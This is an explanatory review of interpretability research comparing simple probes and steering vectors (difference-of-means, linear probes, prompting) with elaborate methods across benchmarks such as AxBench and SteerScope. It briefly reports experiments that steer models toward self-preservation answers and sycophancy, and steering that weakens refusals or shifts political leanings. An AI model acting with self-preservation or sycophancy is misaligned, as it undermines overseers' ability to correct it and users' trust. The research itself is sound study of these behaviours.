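# Why simple baselines keep matching sophisticated model-steering and probing methods

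## What are probes and steering vectors, and which ones count as simple?

A large language model produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. For each token, it computes long lists of numbers. Interpretability researchers, who study what happens inside such models, use these numbers in two ways. A probe is a classifier that uses them to detect a concept, such as whether a statement is true. A steering vector is a direction that researchers add to them while the model generates text, to change its behaviour. In AI safety work, a probe might flag a false statement that looks plausible, and a steering vector might reduce flattery or increase refusals without retraining the model.

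Researchers have proposed many methods for probing and steering, some of which take a lot of compute to train. In several comparisons, the elaborate methods did no better than a difference between two averages, a linear classifier, or a plain request in the prompt. Forecasters saw a similar pattern in the M-competitions, a series of public contests between forecasting methods, though we can only apply lessons from those contests to language models by analogy.

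### Activations, layers and directions

These models are stacks of layers. Each layer computes something from a token's current list of numbers and adds the result back to the list, as *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering* (Turner, Thiergart and colleagues, 2023) describes. After the last layer, the model converts the list into a prediction of the next token. The list for one token at one layer is called an activation. An activation has 1,600 numbers in GPT-2-XL, an older model, and 2,304 in Gemma-2-2B, a small open model from Google that appears repeatedly in this research.

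A list of 2,304 numbers fixes a point in a space of 2,304 dimensions, just as two numbers fix a point on a sheet of paper. Distance and direction work the same way in both. According to the linear representation hypothesis, concepts correspond to directions in the larger space. The idea goes back to work on word embeddings, which represent each word as a list of numbers. In that work, the step from "king" to "queen" was roughly the same as the step from "man" to "woman". If truth or politeness also has a direction, one list of numbers might be enough to detect it and to change it.

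Researchers dispute how far the hypothesis holds. Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, separate a strong version, that every concept has a direction, from a weak one, that some do. Counterexamples have refuted the strong version. Some models, for instance, place the days of the week on a circle, which no single direction can capture. The weak version is very hard to refute, so Lee and colleagues argue that a claim that a concept has a direction is definite only for a stated model, layer, concept and dataset. Their clearest case is a small model that other researchers trained on moves from the board game Othello. Linear probes for whether a square held a black or a white piece reached only 62 to 75% accuracy. When the concept was redefined as whether the piece belonged to the player about to move or to the opponent, linear probes on the same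 activations reached 99%.

In *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025) describe one way such directions might form. They trained a one-layer model on data in which true statements tend to appear near other true statements, and false near false, so telling the two apart helps to predict the next tokens. The model first memorised individual facts, and a linear separation of true from false emerged only much later. This result comes from a toy setting, with some supporting evidence from full-sized models.

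### Difference-of-means, worked by hand

The simplest way to find a direction is to collect activations on examples with the concept and on examples without it, average each group, and subtract:

w = (average activation with the concept) − (average activation without it)

Papers also call the difference-of-means DiffMean, mass-mean or, in one form, CAA. Suppose each activation had only two numbers. Three examples with the concept give (4, 1), (5, 3) and (6, 2), which average to (5, 2). Three examples without it give (1, 2), (2, 0) and (3, 1), which average to (2, 1). The difference-of-means is (5, 2) − (2, 1) = (3, 1).

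We detect the concept by taking the dot product of an activation h with w, which means multiplying the numbers pair by pair and adding the products. The activation (4, 1) scores 3×4 + 1×1 = 13. The other two positive examples score 18 and 20, and the three negative ones score 5, 6 and 10. A threshold of 12, halfway between the two groups' average scores, classifies all six correctly.

Steering multiplies the direction w by a strength α and adds the result to the activation h, giving h + αw. Starting from (2, 1), the average without the concept, a strength of 1 gives (5, 2), the average with it. A strength of −1 gives (−1, 0), which is further from the concept. A strength of 2 gives (8, 3), which lies outside the range of the examples. Real models tend to produce worse text when the push is that large, so the choice of strength has to balance the steering effect against text quality. Many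 implementations first scale w to length 1, here (0.95, 0.32), so that α alone sets the size of the push.

Using the same list of numbers as both a steering vector and a probe hides a difference between them. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (Yao, Li and Liu, 2026) sets out this difference formally. A steering vector is a displacement, while a probe is a set of weights used to compute a score. Suppose we made the first number in every activation ten times larger by expressing it in smaller units. The displacement (3, 1) would have to become (30, 1) to produce the same shift, but the weights (3, 1) would have to become (0.3, 1) to produce the same scores. The two lists coincide only under a particular choice of scale, which the model is not guaranteed to use.

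### Where the simple methods came from

By 2016, researchers in image generation were subtracting averages to add attributes to pictures. For language models, the more elaborate method came first. In 2022, researchers fitted steering vectors by gradient descent, which adjusts numbers step by step to reduce an error. In 2023, Turner and colleagues made steering vectors without fitting. They ran a model on a single pair of prompts, such as "Love" and "Hate", subtracted one set of activations from the other, and added the result during generation.

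A direction computed from a single pair of prompts is noisy. Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023, often cited as Rimsky et al.) averaged over hundreds of pairs in *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*. Each pair was the same multiple-choice question with two different answer letters, one matching the behaviour and one opposing it. They subtracted the activations at the answer letter so that most of what the two prompts shared would cancel.

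*The Geometry of Truth* (Marks and Tegmark, 2023) studied difference-of-means as a probe for true and false statements. In the larger models, it classified about as accurately as other probes. Adding its direction also did more than adding the other probes' directions to make the models treat false statements as true, and true ones as false, in seven of eight experimental conditions. *Representation Engineering* (Zou, Phan and colleagues, 2023) presented a different method, linear artificial tomography (LAT), as a baseline for others to improve on.

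### The other methods

A **logistic-regression probe** is the standard linear probe. It gives each number in the activation a weight, and an optimiser adjusts the weights until the weighted sum predicts the labels as well as possible. Marks and Tegmark point out that when a straight line can separate the two groups perfectly, as in the example above, the method settles on the line with the widest gap on either side. Only the examples nearest the boundary determine this line. Here those are (4, 1) and (3, 1), so the fitted direction is (1, 0), which gives the second number no weight. Difference-of-means used all six examples, and its direction did give the second number some weight.

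Marks and Tegmark also give a version of difference-of-means that corrects for how the numbers vary within each group. It multiplies w by the inverse of the covariance matrix, the table of how each pair of quantities varies together. In the example, the correction doesn't change the direction, because the two numbers vary equally and independently. If the first number had four times the variance of the second, the corrected direction would be proportional to (0.75, 1) and would give more weight to the second. The corrected method is linear discriminant analysis, which R. A. Fisher published in 1936. With unlimited data and the same covariance in both groups, it gives the same direction as logistic regression.

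**Principal components and LAT.** Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the direction along which a set of activations spreads out most. The three positive examples above spread most along (1, 1), which differs from both directions found so far. In general, the widest spread may reflect sentence length or topic more than the concept. LAT is meant to reduce this problem by applying PCA to differences between pairs of activations. It works best when the two examples in a pair differ only in the concept.

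**SAE feature.** A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a network trained without labels to represent each activation as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary. Each feature has one set of weights for detection and one direction for steering. Another language model usually writes a short description of each feature, and users search these descriptions for one that fits. Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024) released *Gemma Scope*, a large public collection of SAEs for the Gemma 2 models, partly because training such a collection cost too much for most researchers outside industry.

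A **learned vector** is trained by gradient descent so that adding it to the activations makes the model as likely as possible to produce a set of example responses. It is the simplest kind of learned intervention, which is a change to activations fitted on a training objective. A variant, ReFT-r1, trains one direction jointly for detection and steering.

Fine-tuning changes a model's weights, the stored numbers that turn one layer's activations into the next layer's. **Low-rank fine-tuning (LoRA)** limits the change in each weight matrix to a product of two thin matrices. For a square matrix with 2,304 rows, a rank-4 change needs about 18,000 new numbers, compared with 5.3 million for an unrestricted change.

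In **prompt steering**, the user asks for the concept in the prompt and leaves the activations alone. *From Weights to Activations* (Ostermann, Gurgurov and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three families of methods by what they modify: fine-tuning changes weights, prompting changes the input, and steering changes activations.

The table shows what each method requires. Most entries follow the set-up in *AXBENCH* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark that ran all of these methods on the same concepts. The amount of text used to train the SAE comes from *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* (2026), which lists 4 billion tokens for the smallest Gemma Scope dictionaries and 16 billion for the largest.

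| Method | What it estimates (Gemma-2-2B) | Data | Labels for the concept? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difference-of-means | Two averages of 2,304 numbers | 72 examples with the concept, 72 without | Yes |
| Logistic-regression probe | 2,304 weights, by optimisation | The same 144 | Yes |
| PCA | The direction of widest spread | The 72 positive examples | Only to pick out the positives |
| LAT | The direction of widest spread among paired differences | 144 here; typically 5 to 128 in Zou and colleagues | Not for the direction; a few to fix its sign and the layer |
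| SAE feature | About 75 million weights, shared by some 16,000 features | 4 billion tokens of ordinary text | No, though labels can help to choose the feature |
| Learned vector | 2,304 numbers, by gradient descent through the model | The 72 positive examples | Positives only |
| LoRA | Two thin matrices for each weight matrix it adapts | The 72 positive examples | Positives only |
| Prompt steering | Nothing | None | No, only a description of the concept |

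"Simple" in this literature usually means difference-of-means, a linear probe or a prompt. A learned vector and a difference-of-means vector are both lists of 2,304 numbers, so size does not explain the grouping. They differ in how the numbers are found. Difference-of-means uses averaging, while a learned vector requires a search through the workings of the whole model. Logistic regression is in between because its search is small and well understood. A prompt is simple only for the person who types it, since it relies on everything the model learned about following instructions, and in Wu and colleagues' benchmark a second language model wrote the prompts.

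The simple steering methods also involve tuning. Turner and colleagues searched for the best layer and strength. Wu and colleagues tried 14 strengths for every concept, chose the best on one half of the test instructions and scored it on the other half. Panickssery and colleagues tried every layer and compared the effects on the same kind of held-out questions they used to report results, which probably makes the method look slightly better than it is.

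### Two measures

Papers usually report detection results as an AUROC, the chance that a detector scores a random positive example above a random negative one. Random guessing gives 0.5, and a perfect score is 1. In the worked example, the positives scored 13, 18 and 20 and the negatives 5, 6 and 10. The positive has the higher score in all nine possible pairs, so the AUROC is 1. If the last negative had scored 14 instead of 10, it would have scored above the 13, and the AUROC would be 8/9, or 0.89. AUROC needs no threshold and doesn't account for how rare the concept is, so a detector with an AUROC of 0.95 can still raise mostly false alarms when one passage in a thousand contains the concept.

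Steering is harder to score, because strong steering can make a model repeat the concept endlessly and ignore the question. Wu and colleagues have a language model rate each response 0, 1 or 2 on whether the concept is present, whether the response fits the instruction, and whether it is fluent. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings, which is 3 divided by the sum of their reciprocals, or 0 if any rating is 0. Ratings of 2, 1 and 1 give 3 / (0.5 + 1 + 1) = 1.2, while ratings of 2, 2 and 0 give 0, although both sets have an ordinary average of 1.33. Each response therefore scores either 0 or at least 1, so if a method averages less than 0.5, more than half of its responses were rated 0 on at least one count.

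### Three separate claims

People often summarize the evidence as "simple methods win", which combines three claims. Each claim compares simple methods with different alternatives on a different measure, and any one could be true even if the other two were false.

The claim that difference-of-means beats SAEs compares two ways of obtaining a direction, whether for detection or steering. Difference-of-means uses labelled examples of the concept being tested, whereas the SAE was trained before anyone named the concept and may have no matching feature, or a badly described one. A win for difference-of-means is good evidence about which method to use when labels are available. It is weaker evidence about whether SAEs find real structure, and it is no evidence about cases where nobody yet knows which concept to look for.

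Another claim is that linear probes perform as well as more complex probes, such as small neural networks or classifiers that combine many tokens flexibly. This claim is only about detection, and the comparison is cleaner because both kinds of probe normally train on the same labels. The result depends on whether the model represents the concept along a direction and on how many examples are available to train a more complex probe.

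The strongest claim is that prompting beats all steering. That includes steering with difference-of-means as well as with SAEs and learned vectors, so evidence for this claim is not evidence that simple arithmetic on activations works well. Wu and colleagues' results on two Gemma models support this claim and the one about SAEs, but have little bearing on richer probes. Earlier results were more favourable to steering. Panickssery and colleagues measured the probability Llama 2 13B assigned to answers that expressed a wish for self-preservation. It was 0.35 with no intervention, 0.52 with a prompt asking for the behaviour, 0.63 with the steering vector and 0.78 with both. For sycophancy, however, the prompt alone reached 0.67, and adding the vector lowered that to 0.63. These were multiple-choice questions, a much easier test than open-ended writing, and the researchers acknowledged that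 a longer search might have found better prompts. Even so, the self-preservation figures show that a vector can add to the effect of a prompt, which comparing one against the other doesn't test.

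## How do simple baselines fare in tests of steering?

The multiple-choice questions that Panickssery and colleagues used don't test whether a steered model can still write a usable paragraph. The main evidence on that comes from benchmarks with free-form answers. The best known is AxBench, which Wu and colleagues released in January 2025. On average, prompting steered better than every other method they tried. Difference-of-means beat SAE features but did much worse than most of the interventions trained by gradient descent. Other researchers have since studied newer methods, side effects and more models, and some of their results qualify these findings.

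### AxBench

Wu and colleagues took their 500 concepts from the descriptions of Gemma Scope's SAE features. This gives SAEs an advantage, because the dictionary already has a feature labeled with each concept. A language model wrote the 144 training examples for each concept.

To test steering, the researchers gave the steered model ordinary instructions unrelated to the concept. The model had to follow each instruction and also bring in the concept. If the concept were gardening, a good answer to a question about tax returns would explain tax returns and mention gardening. The researchers used ten instructions for each concept, five for choosing among the 14 steering strengths and five for scoring. Five answers are a small sample for choosing a strength, so the choice was probably often poor, especially for methods whose answers mostly scored 0.

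The tests were repeated at two layers in each of two models, the instruction-tuned versions of Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B. The table gives averages over the four settings. LoReFT, the best of the activation methods, learns a few directions and how far to move the activation along each. For detection, prompting means asking a language model whether the text contains the concept. The word-count classifier uses only the text, not the model's activations.

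| Method in AxBench | Overall steering score (0 to 2) | Detection AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt | 0.894 | 0.929 |
| LoReFT | 0.741 | not tested |
| LoRA | 0.615 | not tested |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.543 | 0.938 |
| Difference-of-means | 0.239 | 0.942 |
| SAE feature, chosen by description | 0.165 | 0.695 |
| SAE feature, chosen with labels | 0.157 | 0.917 |
| LAT | 0.127 | 0.712 |
| PCA | 0.105 | 0.652 |
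| Linear probe | 0.098 | 0.940 |
| Learned vector | 0.026 | 0.912 |
| Word counts | not applicable | 0.914 |

No response can score between 0 and 1, so the averages put bounds on how often each method worked at all. Between 45% and 89% of the prompted responses must have received a non-zero rating on all three counts. For difference-of-means the range is 12% to 24%, so at least three in four responses failed outright. The linear probe's direction worked on at most 10% of responses. Although difference-of-means beat SAE features, both methods usually failed.

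Prompting outscored LoReFT only on the larger model. Both scored about 0.71 on Gemma-2-2B, but on Gemma-2-9B prompting scored 1.07 and LoReFT 0.77. One likely reason is that larger models follow instructions better. If so, prompting should become harder to beat as models improve. Scores also depended heavily on the choice of layer. Difference-of-means dropped from 0.297 at the earlier layer of the small model to 0.178 at the later one, and from 0.322 to 0.158 in the large model.

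The plain learned vector came last, even though it was trained by gradient descent. ReFT-r1 also learns a single direction and scored about twenty times as high, so the training objective and fitting details matter at least as much as whether the direction is trained at all.

Detection produced a very different ranking from steering. Difference-of-means had the highest AUROC, and the linear probe came second, 0.002 behind. The probe was nearly useless for steering, probably because its weights are not a displacement in activation space. Word counts reached an AUROC of 0.914. On this benchmark, the words in the text provide most of the information a detector needs, so a high AUROC is weak evidence that a method has extracted anything from the activations that a keyword filter would miss.

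The two SAE rows differ in how features were chosen. Choosing them by AUROC on labelled examples, rather than by their written descriptions, raised detection from 0.695 to 0.917. The dictionary therefore did contain features that tracked the concepts, but the descriptions had often pointed to the wrong ones. The same change did not improve steering at all. A feature that fires on a concept may do little to make the model express it, and other researchers have since reported much better SAE steering after choosing features by their effect on the output.

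### Side effects

AxBench checks only whether a steered answer is fluent and on topic. In *Does Steering Break Your Model?*, Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) looked for other damage. Their benchmark, SteerScope, reuses AxBench's 500 concepts, its prompt templates and its judge, OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini. They ran 23 methods on the same two Gemma models, along with a control that computes a difference-of-means from shuffled labels, so its direction is unrelated to the concept.

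The researchers scored the methods on 15 metrics. One is the concept rating, and eleven measure side effects: relevance to the instruction, fluency, general knowledge, language understanding, mathematics, adherence to checkable instructions, truthfulness, two kinds of social bias, compliance with harmful requests and refusal of harmless ones. The other three measure how well steering carries over to other languages, how many training examples it needs, and how much it depends on the choice of examples. To summarise the side effects, the researchers divided each change by the metric's range and averaged the eleven results into a composite score. A score of 0.10 means an average loss of ten percentage points.

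No activation method put more of the concept into the text than prompt steering without also doing more damage on this composite. For example, across 50 of the concepts on Gemma-2-9B, prompt steering raised the concept rating by 1.08 points out of 2 and lowered relevance and fluency by about 0.04 each. Difference-of-means raised the concept rating by only 0.46 and lowered relevance by 0.38 and fluency by 0.14.

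The strongest activation method was A-PSR, a recent method designed to mimic prompting. It adds a learned direction at every layer, and a small gate sets the strength for each token. A-PSR raised the concept rating by 1.41 points, far more than prompting did, but lowered relevance by 0.20 and fluency by 0.10. It beats prompting on AxBench's overall score, which combines only these three ratings. It falls behind only in having larger side effects, and its composite score across all eleven metrics was 0.12.

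No method Yang and colleagues tested had both a stronger effect and less damage than prompt steering, but this doesn't show that prompting is best. Someone who needs the concept in nearly every answer might reasonably accept A-PSR's side effects. Activation methods also let the user adjust the steering strength directly, and a prompt has no equivalent setting.

Weighting the eleven metrics equally is an arbitrary choice, so the researchers tested how much the results depended on it. They drew a million random sets of weights and counted how often no other method beat prompt steering on both concept and side effects. When all weightings were equally likely, this happened in 99.8% of draws on the small model and 99.9% on the large one. When nearly all the weight fell on one or two metrics, the figures dropped to 89% and 92%. A user who cares about only one side effect, such as the effect on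 mathematics, may therefore find a method that beats prompting there.

At low strengths, certain vectors had the side effect of slightly raising the small model's score on general-knowledge questions. When the researchers reversed the vectors, the gains vanished or turned into losses. If small disturbances were helpful in general, the direction would not matter, so the concept itself seems to interact with the ability being tested.

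### Training-free and trained methods

Yang and colleagues call a method optimisation-free if it computes its direction from averages, principal components or an existing SAE, with no gradient descent for the concept. Difference-of-means is one such method, as are several recent and much more elaborate ones. Spherical Steering rotates the activation towards the concept without changing its length, HiDRA maps activations into a space with more dimensions and steers there, and AUSteer picks out individual units and steers each with its own strength. As a group, the optimisation-free methods had less effect than the trained ones for the same amount of damage.

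Difference-of-means ranked first within the group. The table shows each method's gain in overall steering score over the unsteered model. HyperSteer is a separate network, trained on many concepts, that takes a description of a concept and produces a steering vector for it. The one-sentence prompt is a fixed instruction to include content related to the concept. In ordinary prompt steering, a language model writes a tailored prompt instead.

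| Method in SteerScope | 2B, 144 examples | 9B, 144 examples | 2B, 24 examples | 9B, 24 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A-PSR | 0.95 | 1.18 | 0.63 | 0.91 |
| Prompt steering (no examples) | 0.84 | 1.03 | 0.79 | 1.06 |
| One-sentence prompt (no examples) | 0.60 | 0.98 | 0.62 | 1.06 |
| LoReFT | 0.88 | 0.92 | 0.53 | 0.59 |
| HyperSteer | 0.58 | 0.91 | 0.25 | 0.71 |
| LoRA | 0.80 | 0.69 | 0.39 | 0.09 |
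| ReFT-r1 | 0.45 | 0.58 | 0.10 | 0.23 |
| Difference-of-means | 0.22 | 0.35 | 0.03 | 0.21 |
| Linear probe | 0.09 | 0.21 | 0.01 | 0.14 |
| SAE feature, chosen by description | 0.07 | 0.08 | 0.03 | 0.07 |
| Spherical Steering | 0.05 | 0.02 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Shuffled labels | −0.01 | 0.03 | −0.02 | 0.01 |

With all 144 examples, difference-of-means outscored every other optimisation-free method on both Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B. It also outscored ODESteer, which fits a nonlinear classifier and moves the activation along the classifier's slope in ten small steps. ODESteer gained 0.03 on the 2B model and 0.04 on the 9B model. AUSteer did no better than the shuffled labels. Difference-of-means outscored 10 of the 22 other methods on the 2B model and 11 on the 9B model.

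These failures may partly reflect the settings used. Yang and colleagues ran each of the elaborate methods with one fixed set of internal settings and varied only the strength. Spherical Steering or ODESteer might do better if their designers tuned them carefully, while difference-of-means has no internal settings to tune. Still, someone using a published method is in much the same position as Yang and colleagues were.

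The choice of layers also gave the trained methods an advantage. Yang and colleagues applied every single-layer method at layer 20, because the trained versions of HyperSteer and two other methods exist only for that layer. Layer 20 is about halfway through the large model but more than three quarters of the way through the small one, and AxBench had found that difference-of-means does worse at the later of two layers. Among the best performers, LoReFT and LoRA change four layers, and A-PSR changes all of them.

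Acting on many layers explains part of the trained methods' lead on Gemma-2-2B, but much less of it on Gemma-2-9B. A single-layer version of A-PSR gained 0.32 on Gemma-2-2B, compared with 0.95 for the full version. On Gemma-2-9B, the single-layer version gained 0.93, nearly three times as much as difference-of-means at the same layer.

### How many examples each method needs

A method that has more parameters to fit should need more data, so a comparison made with 144 examples may not hold for a researcher who has 20. Yang and colleagues retrained every method on 6, 12, 36 and 72 examples per concept and measured how much of its full effect each kept. HyperSteer and difference-of-means kept a relatively large share with a few examples. A-PSR, LoRA, ReFT-r1 and FLAS, another method built on a shared network, needed more data to approach their full effect. The methods did not always improve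 steadily with more data.

The right-hand columns of the table come from a separate experiment, in which the researchers averaged results over five different sets of 24 examples. They also used different prompts and turned off random sampling, so these columns are only roughly comparable with the left-hand ones. Even the scores in the two prompt rows, which don't depend on training examples, differed by up to 0.08 between the experiments.

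On Gemma-2-9B, cutting the data to 24 examples changed the order of the methods in the middle of the ranking. LoRA gained twice as much as difference-of-means with the full data, but less than half as much with 24 examples. FLAS also fell behind difference-of-means, dropping from 0.85 to 0.17. ReFT-r1's large lead over difference-of-means shrank to 0.02. For these methods, whether training beats averaging depends on the amount of data.

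But keeping a large share of a small effect has limited value. With 24 examples, A-PSR still gained more than four times as much as difference-of-means. LoReFT, HyperSteer and single-layer A-PSR also stayed well ahead. HyperSteer's result is less surprising, since its network had learned from other concepts before it saw the 24 examples.

On the small model, even the claim about shares looks doubtful at 24 examples. Difference-of-means gained 0.03, compared with 0.22 in the full-data experiment, and this gain was smaller than the typical variation of 0.04 from one set of examples to another. The unfavourable layer may partly explain the small gain. The researchers also kept each method's strength at the value that had worked best with full data, which might not suit a noisier direction.

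Prompts have an advantage in this comparison because they need no examples. In the 24-example experiment on the large model, the fixed one-sentence prompt did as well as the tailored one, though it had larger side effects on relevance. This suggests that prompting probably doesn't win only because a second language model writes the prompts.

### Other languages, models and behaviours

A vector computed from English examples may not work the same way in other languages. When Yang and colleagues gave the steered models instructions in Chinese, Korean, Italian and Spanish, the answers usually still expressed the concept, but their quality fell. On Gemma-2-2B, difference-of-means raised the concept rating by 0.31 in both English and the other languages. However, it lowered relevance by 0.27 in English and 0.61 in the other languages, and fluency by 0.26 and 0.58. Overall it kept 46% of its English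 gain, while prompt steering kept all of it. On the larger model the gap was small, with difference-of-means keeping 88% and prompt steering 95%.

*FaithSteer-BENCH* (Ding, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested reliability on a wider range of models. It compared four methods: CAA (difference-of-means), PCA, a variant of PCA, and inference-time intervention (ITI), which steers along the direction of a trained linear classifier. The tests covered eight behaviours, including refusal, sycophancy and a wish for survival, and used two-option questions like those of Panickssery and colleagues. The researchers chose one steering strength per method and model on separate data and held it fixed, as someone deploying the method would have to.

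The main results cover four models: two sizes of Llama 2, Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-7B. CAA gave the desired answer a higher average probability than PCA did in 29 of the 32 combinations of model and behaviour. It beat ITI in 22 and lost to it in 8. CAA also did the least harm to other abilities. On the smaller Llama model, it changed scores on four general benchmarks by no more than about a percentage point, while PCA lowered three of them by 14 to 20 points. ITI did respectably here, whereas the linear probe failed almost completely in AxBench. This may be because multiple choice is the easier test.

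Ding and colleagues reached a harsher conclusion after setting pass marks for control, utility and robustness. A steered model passed on control if it gave the desired answer an average probability of at least 0.70, improved on the unsteered model by at least 0.15, and behaved consistently across inputs. It passed on utility if it lost no more than two points of general ability, and on robustness if it kept at least 80% of its score under the worst of several changes to the prompt. They reported full verdicts for CAA and ITI on refusal. All eight combinations of method and model failed on control. Every model steered with CAA passed on utility, but none steered with ITI did. Only CAA on Gemma-7B passed on robustness.

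The failures on control partly reflect where the models started. The smaller Llama model already gave the refusing answer a probability of 0.65 without steering, and CAA raised it to 0.77, short of the required improvement. Gemma-7B improved enough, from 0.42 to 0.58, but ended below the 0.70 threshold. The researchers chose thresholds that seemed acceptable given results on development data, so a failure means that the effect was modest by one reasonable standard, not that there was no effect.

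The verdicts on robustness are harder to defend. For most models, the most damaging change was encoding the question in Base64, which turns text into a string of letters and digits. Scores under this change were close to 0.5 for every method and model, which is what guessing gives with two options. Most likely, models of this size could not read the encoded question, which would not be a fault of the steering vector. Because the pass mark is relative to the normal score, a method that normally does better is then more likely to fail. CAA failed on the larger Llama model, where it fell from 0.75 to 0.48 (64% of its normal score), but passed on Gemma-7B, where it fell from 0.58 to 0.48 (83%).

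Milder changes had mixed effects. Giving the model a new role or changing the answer labels from letters to numbers raised CAA's refusal scores in some models and lowered them in others, by at most 0.11. Directly instructing the model to take a particular stance lowered the scores more on three of the four models. CAA's refusal scores hardly changed when Ding and colleagues computed the vector from a tenth of the examples, although they list scarce data among the conditions that weaken steering. The averages across three draws were 0.80, 0.74, 0.66 and 0.57 on the four models, compared with 0.77, 0.75, 0.66 and 0.58 with all the data. So difference-of-means did work with few examples on this easier task.

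In *SteeringSafety*, Siu, Crispino and colleagues (2025) compared steering methods on safety-related behaviours in three models from different companies. They also found the difference-of-means baseline a generally consistent choice, although results varied with the combination of method, model and behaviour. Some combinations badly degraded safety in areas the steering was not meant to change. In the 2026 version of the paper, steering on hallucination also shifted the models' political leanings, by as much as 21% to the right in one model and 19% to the left in another.

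*Steering off Course* (Da Silva, Sethuraman and colleagues, 2025) covered more models than any other test, but it did not include difference-of-means. It tested three well-known methods, which their inventors had tried on a handful of models, on up to 36 models from 14 families, with 1.5 to 70 billion parameters. Two of the methods try to compress worked examples into a vector. A prompt with worked examples might list five pairs such as "hot, cold" and then ask for the opposite of a new word. The function vector method averages the outputs of selected attention heads, the parts of a model that carry information between tokens, over many such prompts. Adding the resulting vector should make the model give opposites with no examples in the prompt. The task vector method instead replaces the activation at one layer with one taken from a prompt that contains examples.

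The researchers compared each vector with the five-example prompt it was meant to replace, on 11 tasks such as opposites, capital cities and translation. With the original settings, function vectors reached 90% of the prompt's accuracy in only 20% of the combinations of model and task. After a search over the layer, the strength and the number of attention heads, they reached that level in 52%. Task vectors reached it in 35%. Even after the search, function vectors fully matched the prompt in 28% of combinations, and that figure is generous because the researchers took the best result on the test items themselves.

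One cause of the failures was that the assumption behind function vectors, that a small number of attention heads produce most of the effect, held only for some models. For capital cities in one version of Mistral 7B, the vector had no effect until it included 128 heads, about a tenth of the total, and it kept improving up to 512. Da Silva and colleagues found no features of model design that clearly predicted where the methods fail.

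The remaining method, DoLa, tries to make answers more factual by comparing a model's final predictions with those from an earlier layer. On the original Llama 7B, it raised accuracy on a test of common misconceptions from 26% to 32%. It changed little on most of the other models, and on the largest Qwen 2 model it lowered accuracy from 44% to 39%. DoLa's inventors had tested it only on the Llama 1 family. These results don't measure difference-of-means directly, but they suggest that a result on one or two models guarantees little about others. AxBench and SteerScope both use two models from a single family.

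### Where the benchmarks agree

AxBench and SteerScope rank the methods they share in much the same order. In both, difference-of-means beats PCA, LAT, SAE features and the linear probe's direction, but with 144 examples it loses by a wide margin to ReFT-r1, LoRA and LoReFT. The main exception is the plain learned vector, which is nearly worthless in AxBench and on SteerScope's larger model but beats difference-of-means on SteerScope's smaller one.

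This agreement is not fully independent evidence, because the two benchmarks share their concepts, judge and models. Wu and colleagues checked the judge by having five people rate 30 steered responses each. The raters' scores correlated at 0.58 with the judge's and 0.57 with each other's. Correlations this low mean any single rating is unreliable. Averages over thousands of responses are much less noisy, but they would still carry any bias the judge has towards one style of answer.

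The task also suits prompting, because a request to mention an unrelated topic is easy to put into words and developers train chat models to follow such requests. Prompts may have less of an advantage with behaviours that are hard to describe or that a model does not readily produce when asked. The self-preservation result from Panickssery and colleagues may be an example.

The comparison with other training-free vectors has broader support, because Ding and colleagues also found that difference-of-means beat PCA, using different models, behaviours and scoring. Difference-of-means is hard to beat with a new vector that involves no training, and many elaborate ones have failed to match it. Trained interventions beat it much more easily, at least with a hundred or more examples. Of the trained interventions, only A-PSR beat a well-written prompt on the overall score on both models, and it had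 larger side effects.

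## Do elaborate probes detect more than a linear probe?

AxBench's detection task was too easy to separate good probes from mediocre ones, since even word counts did nearly as well as the best probes. Several groups have compared probes on harder tasks. A probe can be more elaborate than a linear one in its input (SAE features instead of the raw activation), the shape of its decision boundary, or how it combines the scores of many tokens. So far SAE features have not helped, and curved boundaries have helped little. Better ways of combining token scores have made a large difference, mainly on long inputs.

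### SAE features as input

There was good reason to expect SAE features to help. A linear probe on Gemma-2-9B has to fit about 3,500 weights, one for each number in the activation. If an SAE already has a feature for the concept, a probe on SAE features needs only a few weights, so it should learn from fewer examples and be less affected by wrong labels.

Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) tested this idea in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* on 113 datasets, each built around a yes-or-no question about a text, such as whether a headline ran on the front page, whether one sentence follows logically from another, or whether a person or ChatGPT wrote a passage. They ran their main experiments on Gemma-2-9B with the Gemma Scope SAEs and repeated the core ones on Llama-3.1-8B. Each probe read the activation at the last token of the text.

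To build an SAE probe, they averaged every feature over the positive and the negative training examples, kept the 16 or 128 features with the largest differences, and fitted a logistic regression to those. For comparison, they trained five kinds of classifier on the raw activations:

- logistic regression
- logistic regression on a smaller number of principal components
- nearest neighbours, which copies the labels of the most similar training examples
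- XGBoost, which adds up the outputs of many small decision trees
- a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which is a small neural network

The researchers used what they call the "quiver of arrows" test, which simulates a practitioner who trains every available method, picks the one with the highest AUROC on validation data, and then applies it to new data. They compared the AUROC on the new data with and without SAE probes among the available methods. Picking the best of many SAE probes by their test results would have made SAEs look better than they were. A method that wins on some datasets is therefore useful only if the practitioner can identify those datasets from the validation data.

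With up to 1,024 training examples, the imagined practitioner picked an SAE probe for 14 of the 113 datasets, and the average AUROC fell slightly. The researchers had expected SAEs to help little here, because an SAE loses some of the information in an activation, and methods that keep all of that information do better when data is plentiful. They then tried four harder conditions.

| Condition | What the researchers varied | Comparison | Average result |
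|---|---|---|---|
| Scarce data | 2 to 1,024 training examples | All methods, with and without SAE probes | No gain from SAEs |
| Class imbalance | Positives from 5% to 95% of the examples | All methods, with and without SAE probes | No gain from SAEs |
| Wrong labels | 0 to 50% of training labels flipped | One SAE probe against logistic regression | No gain from SAEs |
| Covariate shift | Test texts of a different kind from the training texts, on 8 datasets | One SAE probe against logistic regression | SAE probe worse |

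For wrong labels and covariate shift, the researchers compared two methods directly because the validation data would have misled the practitioner. In the other conditions, SAE probes often looked best on validation data. At some settings the practitioner picked them for as many as 40 datasets, but they did no better on the test data than the methods they replaced.

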